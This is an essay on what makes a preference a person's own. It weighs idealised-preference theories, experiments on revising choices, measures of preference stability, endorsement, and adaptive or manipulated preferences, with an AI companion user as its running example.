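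The phrase is still useful. Perhaps no reasonable order of arguments would lead her to want to talk until dawn before a day at work, and we could then safely say that she wouldn't want this on reflection. And if she has actually thought the matter through, she has reached a particular preference. That preference is hers, even if a different conversation a month earlier would have led her to another.

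### Can one person know what all her lives would be like?

Several of these theories require a person to have full information, which for a choice between ways of living includes knowing what each would be like. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel asked how anyone could have such knowledge. A person might live through each life in turn and remember them all. But some lives depend on not knowing about the others. Someone who remembers a hundred careers and several cities can't find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known anything else. The order would matter too, since a quiet life feels different after an exciting one. She might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is far from clear that she could then hold them all in mind and compare them fairly.

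Connie Rosati added in 1995 that how a life feels depends on the character of the person living it. An adviser who could take up every point of view would have to be so unlike the woman that it isn't obvious why she should care what the adviser wants.

One reply is that most decisions don't need full information. The woman only has to compare talking to the companion every night, which she has already tried, with talking to it two evenings a week, which she could try for a month. Railton's version also helps a little, because the adviser can recommend something to the woman without sharing her tastes. These replies work well for ordinary choices, but accepting them means giving up the idea that one complete point of view settles what is good for her. They also work less well for choices that would change her a great deal, such as having a child, because her tastes may have changed by the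 time she compares the options afterwards.

### Why idealise, and who chooses the conditions?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) raises a more basic difficulty. People who want to know the time have good reason to trust someone with a working watch and decent eyesight, because that person is more likely to be right about a fact that doesn't depend on what they think. But on many of these theories, there is no independent fact about what is good for the woman, because her idealised preferences determine it. So defenders of these theories can't justify idealising her preferences as a way of getting closer to such a fact, and need some other reason to prefer her calm and informed wants to her present ones.

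The most convincing reply is that people's wants are about things in the world, and people can be wrong about those things. Fred wanted a diamond, so telling him where it is helps him get what he already wanted. Sobel has defended idealisation along these lines, arguing that a better-informed person responds to the option as it really is.

That reply covers facts, but most theories also require qualities such as calm, consistency or empathy. The woman may know everything relevant about both kinds of evening and still feel differently at midnight and at breakfast. Someone has to decide that her view at breakfast counts for more, and that decision expresses a meta-preference, as Franklin and colleagues argued. They also cite research in which people who decided emotionally were more consistent than people who didn't, so a theorist who values both calm and consistency may have to choose between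 them.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) considers the possible ways of choosing the conditions for reflection and finds problems with each. The facts alone don't determine which procedure to use. The person's current views about how to reflect might, but she may be torn about those too, and it would be odd if they were the only views she couldn't be wrong about. She could use the procedure she would choose if she were idealised, but this is circular until someone says how to idealise her. It also isn't enough that she would approve of a procedure after going through it, because successful brainwashing could pass that test.

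Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists without using false claims or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and has to decide whether a fully informed version of herself would have read it. She may reasonably regard the novel as a kind of brainwashing, even though she would think it had opened her eyes if she read it. Asking what her fully informed self would want is supposed to determine her values, so nobody can settle the matter by checking which version of her has the right ones.

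Carlsmith considers two responses to this. The reasonable procedures might all converge on much the same values, or they might diverge but still agree on enough to be useful, just as some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly where baldness begins. He concludes that a person should treat her idealised selves as advisers, whose advice she can take or leave, and that she partly creates her values by choosing. He seems right about the limits of the procedure, but his view is less useful to someone who has to act on the woman's behalf, because that person can't make those choices for her.

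### The rational agent inside

When people choose inconsistently, some economists try to work out what they would have chosen with complete information, unlimited mental abilities and perfect self-control, and treat that as what they really prefer. In "Preference purification and the inner rational agent" (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that this practice assumes every person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychology that makes mistakes. They saw no evidence from psychology for such an agent.

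Suppose a man chooses cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria display and fruit when fruit is at the front. Seeing cake first makes him feel more like cake, which is not an error of logic or fact. Perfect reasoning therefore wouldn't reveal which he really prefers, and he may have no settled preference between them.

Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an agent of this kind. That is fair when the mistake is clear, as when a man with a nut allergy buys a cake without knowing it contains nuts. But in the cafeteria case, the economist has to explain why the choice is a mistake. One way to avoid imposing an answer is to show people their inconsistencies and ask what they want to do about them.

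### What people do when they break their own principles

The economist Maurice Allais once showed the statistician Leonard Savage some gambles, and Savage's choices violated one of the axioms of his own theory. Savage thought again, changed his choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would also revise their choices.

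Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first looked at six principles of rational choice, shown as diagrams with coloured circles standing for lotteries. These included transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires anyone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A from A and B as well. For each principle, participants could let it determine a choice for them or choose for themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. To test whether people would accept any rule they were shown, the experimenters also offered each principle in reverse. Participants accepted the real principles about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

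They then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The experimenters had picked these choices to tempt them into breaking the principles. Accepting a principle did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted one broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a gap small enough to be chance.

Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a principle they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the principle, do both, or change nothing.

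| Principle | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the principle | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (choose the same way each time) | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence (ignore a part that both lotteries share) | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence (mixing both with a third lottery changes nothing) | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
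| Dominance (take the lottery with better odds throughout) | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All reversed principles | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The few others did something else, such as changing their choices in a way that still broke the principle. So people who resolved a conflict were nearly four times as likely to change their choices as to drop the principle. With the reversed principles, they more often dropped the principle, which suggests they weren't just obeying whatever was on the screen. But they left more than a third of the conflicts alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect tiredness was part of the reason, though the evidence for this in the main experiment was weak.

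A second experiment, run online with 500 people, tested only the independence principle and was less encouraging. When people broke the principle, 31% changed their choices and 24% dropped the principle. The figures for its reverse were almost identical, at 31% and 22%. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the principle, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If careful thinkers came to see the principle as correct, it would be more likely that the high scorers were the ones who favoured changing their choices.

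Two papers from 2026 narrow the original result further. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data and ran a new preregistered experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the principles. But they found good evidence that people regard violations as mistakes only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, and none for the other four principles. They suggest that those four may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

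Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design had made the principles look too good. Next to absurd reversed rules, a sensible one is bound to seem attractive, and nothing on the screen hinted at why anyone might break it. Their experiment had 237 participants in Bonn and left out the reversed rules. The lotteries were also laid out so that people could see what they would have won by choosing differently. One of the choices looked like this:

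| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. Under the dominance principle, a person should therefore choose the first. But someone who does may win nothing and know that the second would have paid €30. Wanting to avoid that regret is an understandable reason to choose the second.

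Under these conditions, participants accepted the four principles tested only 61% of the time on average. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the principle and following it, and intentional if she rejected it and kept breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Herweg and colleagues included people who had never accepted the principle and so had nothing to correct, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck followed up only those who had accepted it. The conditions of reflection probably also explain part of the disagreement, since one design presented the principles more favourably and the other made the reasons for breaking them easier to see.

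These experiments give some support to the idea that people treat a few simple principles as a standard for their own choices, but little to the idea of a fully consistent agent underneath, because people left many conflicts in place after seeing them. The experiments also concern small sums of money, where the principles are unusually precise, while no axiom fixes how many evenings the woman should spend with the companion. Participants in Ohio finished in about an hour, so nobody knows whether those who changed their minds would have made the same revised choices a month later.

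## How preferences become stable, and how stability is measured

Careful thought can produce a preference that doesn't last, like the woman's Sunday plan for two evenings a week, so we need separate evidence about whether it has settled. Researchers have several tests for this, and a preference can pass one and fail another.

### Three senses of stability

The simplest test of stability is to ask a person the same question again and compare the answers. A researcher can also check whether the person still decides by the same rule, giving the same weight to the same considerations. A third test is whether the preference returns after the researcher or something else disturbs it. The working definition of a stabilised preference depends mostly on this third test.

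These tests can disagree. Suppose the woman always decides by weighing how lonely she feels against how tired she is. If someone describes an evening when the two are nearly equal, she might choose the companion on Monday and sleep on Tuesday, though her rule hasn't changed. Her rule could instead change while her answers stay the same. For example, she might choose the companion every night in March because it cheers her up, and every night in June because her friends have stopped calling. And a year of identical evenings is little evidence of what she would do after two weeks without the app.

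Changing answers don't always mean a changing preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who saw the same exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user typed "Hello" and a language model offered to help. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a person who answers this way may have no preference, may construct one on the spot from whatever comes to mind, or may have misread the task.

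Researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% of these to having no preference, 32% to constructing one on the spot and 9% to faulty measurement. In one example of a constructed preference, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive. The percentages are rough because they depend on the researchers' judgement of whether an exchange gave people anything to care about. But a rater who had no preference about "Hello" to begin with should not be described as having an unstable one.

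### How preferences settle

Repetition can turn a behaviour into a habit, and how long this takes depends on the behaviour. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023) estimates that people typically need months to form a habit of going to the gym, but only weeks to form a habit of washing their hands in hospital. The data covered more than 60,000 gym members and 5,200 health workers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Machine Learning Reveals About Forming a Healthy Habit*. Gym-goers whose visits were easier to predict responded less to a programme designed to increase their visits. Their behaviour was therefore more stable in the sense that it changed less when disturbed, although records of visits don't measure how much anyone wanted to go.

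People may also come to value something more because they chose it. In the classic experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, participants rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warn of a serious flaw in this design that Chen and Risen had pointed out in 2010. Suppose a man roughly rates two posters 6 out of 10 each, but likes the first slightly more. He will probably choose the first, and probably rate it higher the second time. The gap between his ratings would then grow even though his preference hadn't changed.

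One remedy is to have some participants choose only after they have given both sets of ratings. If their ratings spread apart just as much, choosing can't be the cause. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that had corrected for the problem (2,191 participants in total) and still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). So choosing does seem to change preferences, though modestly. Kanwal and Tran report that it does so most often when the original preference is weak or uncertain. It is less clear how long the change lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one older experiment in which it held steady for half an hour and another in which it had disappeared after 90 minutes.

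Commitments can keep a behaviour going long enough for it to become stable. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor tested this with workers at a large American company in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*. According to the American Economic Association, some employees could earn $10 for each visit to the company gym, up to $30 a week, for four weeks. The researchers then invited some of them to sign a two-month contract to keep exercising, backed by their own money. The payments alone had only small lasting effects. In the group that could also sign a contract, the change in behaviour was still detectable several years later. The contracts had ended long before, so something else must have kept people going, perhaps a habit they had formed by then. The experiment didn't test whether a private resolution like the woman's, with no money behind it, would work as well.

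Other people's opinions can shift a preference too, but the shift may fade if nothing reinforces it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days* describes an experiment by Yi Huang, Keith Kendrick and Rongjun Yu. Chinese students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces, and after each one saw what they believed was the average rating from 200 other students. Students who rated the faces again one or three days later had moved towards the group's ratings, but the researchers found no such effect among those who came back after a week or three months.

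### Passing fluctuations and lasting change

Asking people twice can't show whether a change will last, but asking three times gives some evidence. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two simple models of how someone's answer *y* changes from one survey to the next:

Active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Settled disposition: yₜ = U + vₜ

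*v* stands for whatever influences the answer on a particular occasion, and *U* is a fixed personal baseline. Under active updating, each influence carries over into later answers, whereas under a settled disposition it disappears by the next survey. Suppose someone answers 2 on a five-point scale and then 4 two years later. The best guess for her next answer is 4 if she is updating, but 3, the average of the two, if she has a settled disposition.

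*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) applied this idea to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults three times each over four years. A few questions went to only some of the groups, so there were 536 sets of answers. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. This result is more striking because the method favours the updating model if even a small share of people make lasting changes.

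This doesn't show that Americans have firm opinions on most of these questions, because someone who has no opinion and answers at random also fits the settled model. Her answers scatter around the same average. The method also can't distinguish a mistake in filling in the survey from a real change of mind that lasts a week, since both are gone by the next interview.

Lasting change was most common in religious behaviour, such as going to church, where the updating model fitted better in 50% of the sets of answers, and in social behaviour, such as going to bars, where it fitted better in 41%. Vaisey and Kiley explain this by social reinforcement. A person who joins a church meets people every week who expect to see her again, whereas nobody may notice if she changes her mind about government spending. This is plausible, but the survey didn't assign anyone to join a church, so it can't rule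 out other explanations.

The same distinction helps in interpreting long-term data on basic values, which are general aims such as security, pleasure or helping others. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. They measured whether people who cared more than others about a value at one time still did so later. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same relative position. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full 12 years.

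The correlation was only 0.53 after one short interval, but it was still 0.44 after six. This implies that much of the short-term movement was measurement error or temporary fluctuation around something durable. If the movement had come entirely from lasting changes that built up as in the updating model, the correlations would have multiplied from survey to survey, leaving only about 0.02 after six intervals.

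Young adults changed most. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.48 for Millennials, the youngest group, and 0.64 for Baby Boomers. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, likewise found in German data that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life. Short surveys may also miss some of the change, because few people in any four-year survey will have a first child or retire while it is running. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that studies with short follow-up tend to find stability, while a growing number with long follow-up find changes after major life transitions.

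### Who should get the kidney?

Surveys of this kind rarely show what rule people use to reach their answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured people's answers and their rules separately, using choices about who should receive a kidney transplant. Researchers have proposed training AI systems on such judgements, and they usually ask each person only once.

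Participants could attend up to five sessions over about two weeks. In each session they saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

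Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. In one of these pairs, the first patient had waited seven years and was of normal weight. The second had waited three years and was underweight, but had two children and a lower chance of rejecting the kidney (2% rather than 5%). The patients were otherwise the same.

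Response stability is the share of times that a participant gave their usual answer to a repeated pair:

RS = times the participant chose their usual patient / times they saw the pair.

Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks the same patient eight times scores 0.8 for stability. The lowest possible score is 0.5, because the usual patient is the one chosen at least half the time. On average, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were most stable when nearly all the features favoured the same patient. They were less stable when participants' earlier choices implied only a slight preference between the two patients, and when participants took more features into account.

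To measure the stability of people's rules, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each participant's 60 choices from a session. The model estimates how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then ran the models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and counted how often they picked the same patient. Since two models will sometimes agree by luck, the measure corrects for this:

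MS = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Model stability tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Someone can get a low score even if their rule hasn't changed, because 60 choices give only a rough estimate of it. In an earlier, smaller study of the same kind, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) simulated a person who followed a fixed rule perfectly. Models fitted to this person's different sessions predicted the same choice for only about 88–90% of pairs, compared with 80–85% for real participants. More than half of the disagreement for real people could therefore come from estimation error. The decline over time that Keswani and colleagues found is harder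 to explain this way, because estimation error shouldn't grow with the number of days between sessions.

They divided participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers | Estimated rule | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with a fairly simple rule and relied increasingly on its most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with a more complex rule and simplified it in the same way |
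| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change in their weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

Dividing at the median guarantees that about half the participants count as unstable on each measure, so the table can't show how common instability is. It does show that the two measures can give different results for the same person, since about a quarter of participants were stable on one and unstable on the other.

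The groups also differed in how well AI models could predict their choices. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on part of each person's choices and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. With a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone picks her usual patient only 80% of the time, even a system that always predicts her usual choice will be wrong 20% of the time. But for people unstable on both measures, networks trained on one session also made more errors as the later sessions went on, which suggests that what the networks had learned was going out of date. This happened for three of the four sessions used for training.

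### Moral change or noise?

Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow a person's legitimate changes of mind, such as those that come from experience and reflection. It should ignore changes caused by tiredness, wandering attention or other morally irrelevant factors, though these are hard to tell apart from legitimate ones.

Suppose a participant considers both patients' waiting time and how many children they have in her first session, but only the number of children by her fourth. She may have concluded that children matter most, or she may have grown tired of reading eight lines about each patient and started looking for one. Either way, she picks the patient with more children, so both explanations predict the same choices. Observing more choices would help researchers estimate her rule more accurately, but it wouldn't tell them why she changed it.

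The people whose answers and rules both kept changing are equally hard to interpret. Their views may not have formed yet, in which case Keswani and colleagues suggest showing them more cases and waiting. But some people may think a decision about someone's life deserves fresh consideration each time. For them, a system could follow their current choices and point out the inconsistencies to them.

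Other evidence could narrow the possibilities. If the participant went back to considering waiting time after a week's rest, tiredness would be the more likely explanation. If she didn't, she might have changed her mind for good reasons, or a shortcut might have become a habit. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. This would help, but the answers may not be accurate, since people in their data with stable answers used few features but tended to report that more of them mattered.

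The study followed members of the public making hypothetical choices over days, so it can't show how much doctors would change their minds over years. A participant whose answers never changed may not have encountered anything that would change those answers.

### A preference with a tipping point

A small model shows why it matters whether anything has disturbed a preference. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let *x* be the strength of the woman's preference for talking to the companion every night, from 0 (none) to 1 (as strong as it can be). Each week it changes to

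x′ = x + x(1 − x)(x − 0.4).

The last bracket determines whether the preference grows or shrinks. It grows when x is above 0.4, perhaps because she talks to the companion often enough to form a habit and her friends stop inviting her out. It shrinks when x is below 0.4, perhaps because other plans fill her evenings. The factor x(1 − x) makes the changes smaller when x is near 0 or 1.

The preference stays where it is if the change is zero, which happens at 0, 0.4 and 1. To see which of these are stable, we can move *x* slightly away from each and ask whether the gap grows or shrinks. For small gaps, each week multiplies the gap by the slope of the formula,

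1 + (−3x² + 2.8x − 0.4).

The slope is 0.6 at 0 and 0.4 at 1, so a preference that moves slightly away from either value returns to it. At 0.4 the slope is 1.24, so a small gap from that value grows by about a quarter each week. The values 0 and 1 are therefore stable resting points, and 0.4 is the tipping point between them.

Suppose the preference stands at 0.45, and a good weekend with friends lowers it to 0.35.

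| | Start | Week 5 | Week 10 | Week 15 | Week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the weekend | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| With the weekend | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

One weekend reverses the outcome. If the preference had been at 0.9, the same weekend would have lowered it to 0.8, and it would have been back above 0.9 within two weeks. A preference at exactly 0.4 would stay there if nothing touched it, so asking her repeatedly would make it look perfectly stable, even though the slightest push would send it to one end or the other.

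Stability in this model is local, meaning that a preference returns to its earlier level only after disturbances below a certain size. A preference at 1 recovers from any single drop of less than 0.6, and a preference at 0 recovers from any single rise of less than 0.4. Her preference for nightly conversation is in that sense harder to dislodge than its absence, but this doesn't make it better for her. The equation and all the numbers would be the same if *x* stood for her preference for seeing friends.

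## When endorsement and stability come apart

The woman's preference for nightly conversation could become stable without her ever endorsing it, and she could endorse a preference for two evenings a week that never becomes stable. Philosophers have treated both endorsement and stability as signs that a preference is a person's own. When a preference has only one of them, we have to decide how much weight to give each.

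### Four combinations

A hypothetical nurse has wanted to do her job for twenty years. She has seriously considered leaving three times, and each time concluded that she would choose nursing again. She wants to quit after a bad month on the ward, but the feeling passes after a fortnight's holiday. She endorses her preference for nursing and it is stable, so anyone trying to help her would get the same answer from her considered judgement as from her settled habits.

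People also endorse preferences they can't keep, and the usual example is a resolution. John Norcross and Dominic Vangarelli followed 200 people who made New Year's resolutions, and reported in 1988 that 77% kept them for a week but only 19% for two years. These figures measure behaviour, and people can break a resolution for different reasons. The woman may have stopped wanting her two evenings a week by Thursday, which would make the preference unstable. Or she may want the plan all week and give in to the craving every night, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, in which case her preference is stable but too weak to control what she does. Locking the app at eleven would help her if she still wants the plan, but if she has dropped it, the lock would enforce a preference she no longer has.

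An endorsed preference can also be short-lived without anything having gone wrong. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, gives the example of idly wanting to flick away a crumb. Someone may be willing to act on this desire and still not mind if it vanished.

Other preferences last without the person's approval. An addict may hate a craving he has had for decades, and a prejudice can last just as long. In a 1991 study, Patricia Devine and colleagues asked people how they would react to gay or Black people in everyday situations, and how they thought they should react. Many expected to react with more prejudice than they thought right, and those who held themselves to unprejudiced standards felt guilty about the difference.

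A passing craving may be neither endorsed nor stable. Frankfurt describes a father who loves his son and is horrified by a sudden desire to kill him. Frankfurt concludes that the desire gives the father no reason to act, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. That seems right about the father, but not about someone who fancies chips on the way home. Unlike the father, she hasn't rejected her desire, because she hasn't thought about it, and it would be odd to say that it gives her no reason to buy chips.

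### Endorsement as a kind of stability

On some accounts, endorsement includes a form of stability. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt argued that a person's higher-order desires represent her own standpoint when she is satisfied with them. As Peeters quotes him, satisfaction is a state of the whole mind that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". The woman might be satisfied in this sense with her wish to crave the companion less, even though the craving continues, because she has no inclination to give up the wish.

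Frankfurt tried to stop the regress of ever-higher desires by appealing to a lack of inclination to change something. This lack isn't a further desire, so it doesn't need to be endorsed in turn.

Satisfaction guarantees little stability. It means that nothing inside the person is pushing her to change now, which would also be true of a preference that the slightest disturbance could change. People can also lack any inclination to change for bad reasons. Peeters objects that satisfaction could just as easily be depression, boredom or resignation. If the woman is too worn out to mind her late nights, she may have no tendency to change them.

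Frankfurt tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the person's lack of inclination to change her condition come from understanding and evaluating it. Rostbøll (2004) objects in *Freedom as Satisfaction?* that if satisfaction requires nothing of her, it ends the regress but looks much like the indifference of a wanton. If it instead requires her to evaluate her condition, she has taken a stance on it, and we can ask whether she endorses that stance. The objection is a good one, but it is weaker against anyone who thinks the stance gets its authority from her reasons rather than her satisfaction.

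In his later lectures, Frankfurt connected endorsement to time more directly, arguing that to care about something is to want it and also to want to go on wanting it. If the woman cares about seeing her friends and notices that she has begun to lose interest, she will regard this as a lapse and try to revive the desire. Caring would then help a preference recover from disturbances, a causal claim that psychologists could test.

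Michael Bratman uses policies where Frankfurt used desires. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he starts from the fact that people make plans and see themselves as agents who persist over time. Some of their policies are about their own desires. The woman might adopt a policy of not counting the craving as a reason for anything after eleven at night, even though she would still have the craving.

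A policy is another attitude, so Bratman has to explain why it should count as her own position when the craving doesn't. He answers that it organises her life over time by connecting what she does tonight with what she decided on Sunday and what she intends for next month. On a view of personal identity that goes back to John Locke, psychological connections like these are part of what makes her the same person from one month to the next. Bratman adds that the policy must not conflict with her other policies about which desires to count. This requirement is his version of satisfaction.

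This explains why a plan she has kept to for a year seems to represent her better than one she dropped on Thursday. But a policy of never treating loneliness as a reason to call anyone could organise her life just as thoroughly, and she might have it only because her family despised neediness. She also might not be better off with all her conflicts settled. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues that being torn sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing.

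### Preferences with a bad history

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form when they unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can get. Suppose a woman's friends stop inviting her out, and over the winter she comes to believe that evenings with them were always tiring. Her preference for a quieter life is stable and she endorses it, but she has it only because the invitations stopped.

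Elster distinguished this kind of adaptation from deliberately training oneself to want what is available, and from learning through experience. One sign of adaptation is that the preference reverses when the option comes back. If her friends start calling again and she is soon out three nights a week, she had probably adapted to their absence. If she had instead learned that she is happier at home, the invitations should make little difference. A preference can therefore survive two weeks abroad and still reverse when the lost option returns, which is the most important test.

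Addiction can produce approval in a different way. Rostbøll notes that Elster distinguished it from sour grapes because it is explained more by the drug's properties than by a general tendency to adapt. But a willing addict may still have adjusted his approval to a craving he can't resist. Rostbøll therefore asks whether the addict is deceiving himself, whether he can evaluate the addiction impartially and whether his reasoning is coherent. He concludes that satisfaction may be necessary for freedom, but that we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied.

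Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) uses two imaginary philosophers to argue for considering how people came to have their preferences. Ann works all hours because, over many years, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is equally talented but has other interests, until the dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up surprised, thinks it over and wholeheartedly approves of her new priorities. The two women now have the same desires, are equally satisfied with them and have equally stable preferences, so a theory that considers only their present states of mind has to treat them alike.

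Mele thinks that Beth isn't autonomous with respect to her new values because she acquired them in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, she didn't arrange this herself, and she can't get rid of them. His condition is negative, in that it rules out a certain kind of history without requiring a particularly good one.

John Christman's test, in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), depends more on the person's own view. A preference passes if the person didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. The test also requires that nothing interfered with her ability to reflect and that she isn't deceiving herself. To apply this to the companion, we could show the woman how her habit formed, including anything the company did to keep her talking. If she would have resisted that process at the time, the habit fails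 the test even though she now enjoys it.

Frankfurt rejects conditions of this kind. Everyone's character has causes from before they were born, and he thinks that such causes, or even blind chance, could produce a person whose desires are in harmony. In his view, the effort she makes now to manage her desires is what counts, "and not the story of how we came to be" in this situation. The nurse may have chosen nursing because her mother was a nurse, and it would be absurd to disqualify her vocation for that reason.

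That is a good reply to the view that people must create their own values from scratch, which Mele and Christman don't hold. They do have to explain which unchosen causes are acceptable. An argument, a friend's example and a month of exhausting night shifts can all change what someone wants, and a history condition must separate the causes that bypass her judgement from those that engage it. Young children are a difficult case, because they have little judgement to bypass. A condition strict enough to rule out instilling values in them would rule out most upbringings. It seems more reasonable to ask whether an upbringing leaves the child able to question those values later.

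The history condition must also cover whether a preference with a bad origin can later become the person's own. Suppose Beth spends the next twenty years examining her love of philosophy, with every opportunity to drop it. By then it seems fair to call it hers. But if the brainwashers also fixed the standards by which she examines it, those twenty years add very little to the case for calling it hers. Christman's test has the same problem. A woman brought up to despise neediness could review her whole childhood and find nothing to resist, because she would be judging it by standards she acquired then. A history condition therefore has to cover the person's ability to judge her preferences as well as the preferences themselves.

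### Defending answers they never gave

Psychologists can produce a mild version of Beth's situation in the laboratory. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces and asked which they found more attractive, then sometimes handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Researchers call this choice blindness.

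*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the effect lasts. Its two experiments, at Lund University in Sweden, had 140 and 232 participants. Participants rated their agreement with 12 political statements on a tablet, using a 100-point scale. One statement was that the state should take over responsibility for schools from local authorities. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant, but the software had secretly moved two of them to the opposite side of the scale. A random half of the participants only had to read out and confirm the answers, while the rest also had to explain them. Everyone rated the four statements again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

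Participants corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the other half as their own. Combining the two experiments gives these average shifts towards the false answer:

| What the participant did | Shift in the same session | Shift a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the altered answer | 3–4 points | About 2 points |
| Accepted it, without having to give reasons | 20 points | 10 points |
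| Accepted it and gave reasons | 30 points | 20 points |

These figures need some care because participants chose whether to accept an altered answer. Those who accepted had been less confident to begin with, and their weaker opinions might have moved anyway. The fairest comparison is between all the altered answers, whether accepted or corrected, and the unaltered ones, because the software picked which to alter at random. In the first experiment, the difference was 13 points in the same session and about 5 a week later. In the second, it was 12 and about 7. Roughly a quarter of the altered answers were on the other side of the scale a week later, compared with 12% and 17% of the unaltered ones. False feedback therefore changed attitudes for at least a week, though by less than the table suggests.

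The same caution applies to giving reasons. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that participants' views shifted considerably more when they had to defend an answer, and this was true for the altered answers they accepted. But participants who had to explain themselves also corrected more of the altered answers. Across all altered answers, having to give reasons increased the shift by only about 3 points in each experiment, which could be chance. Participants who spoke for longer in defence of an accepted answer also didn't shift more.

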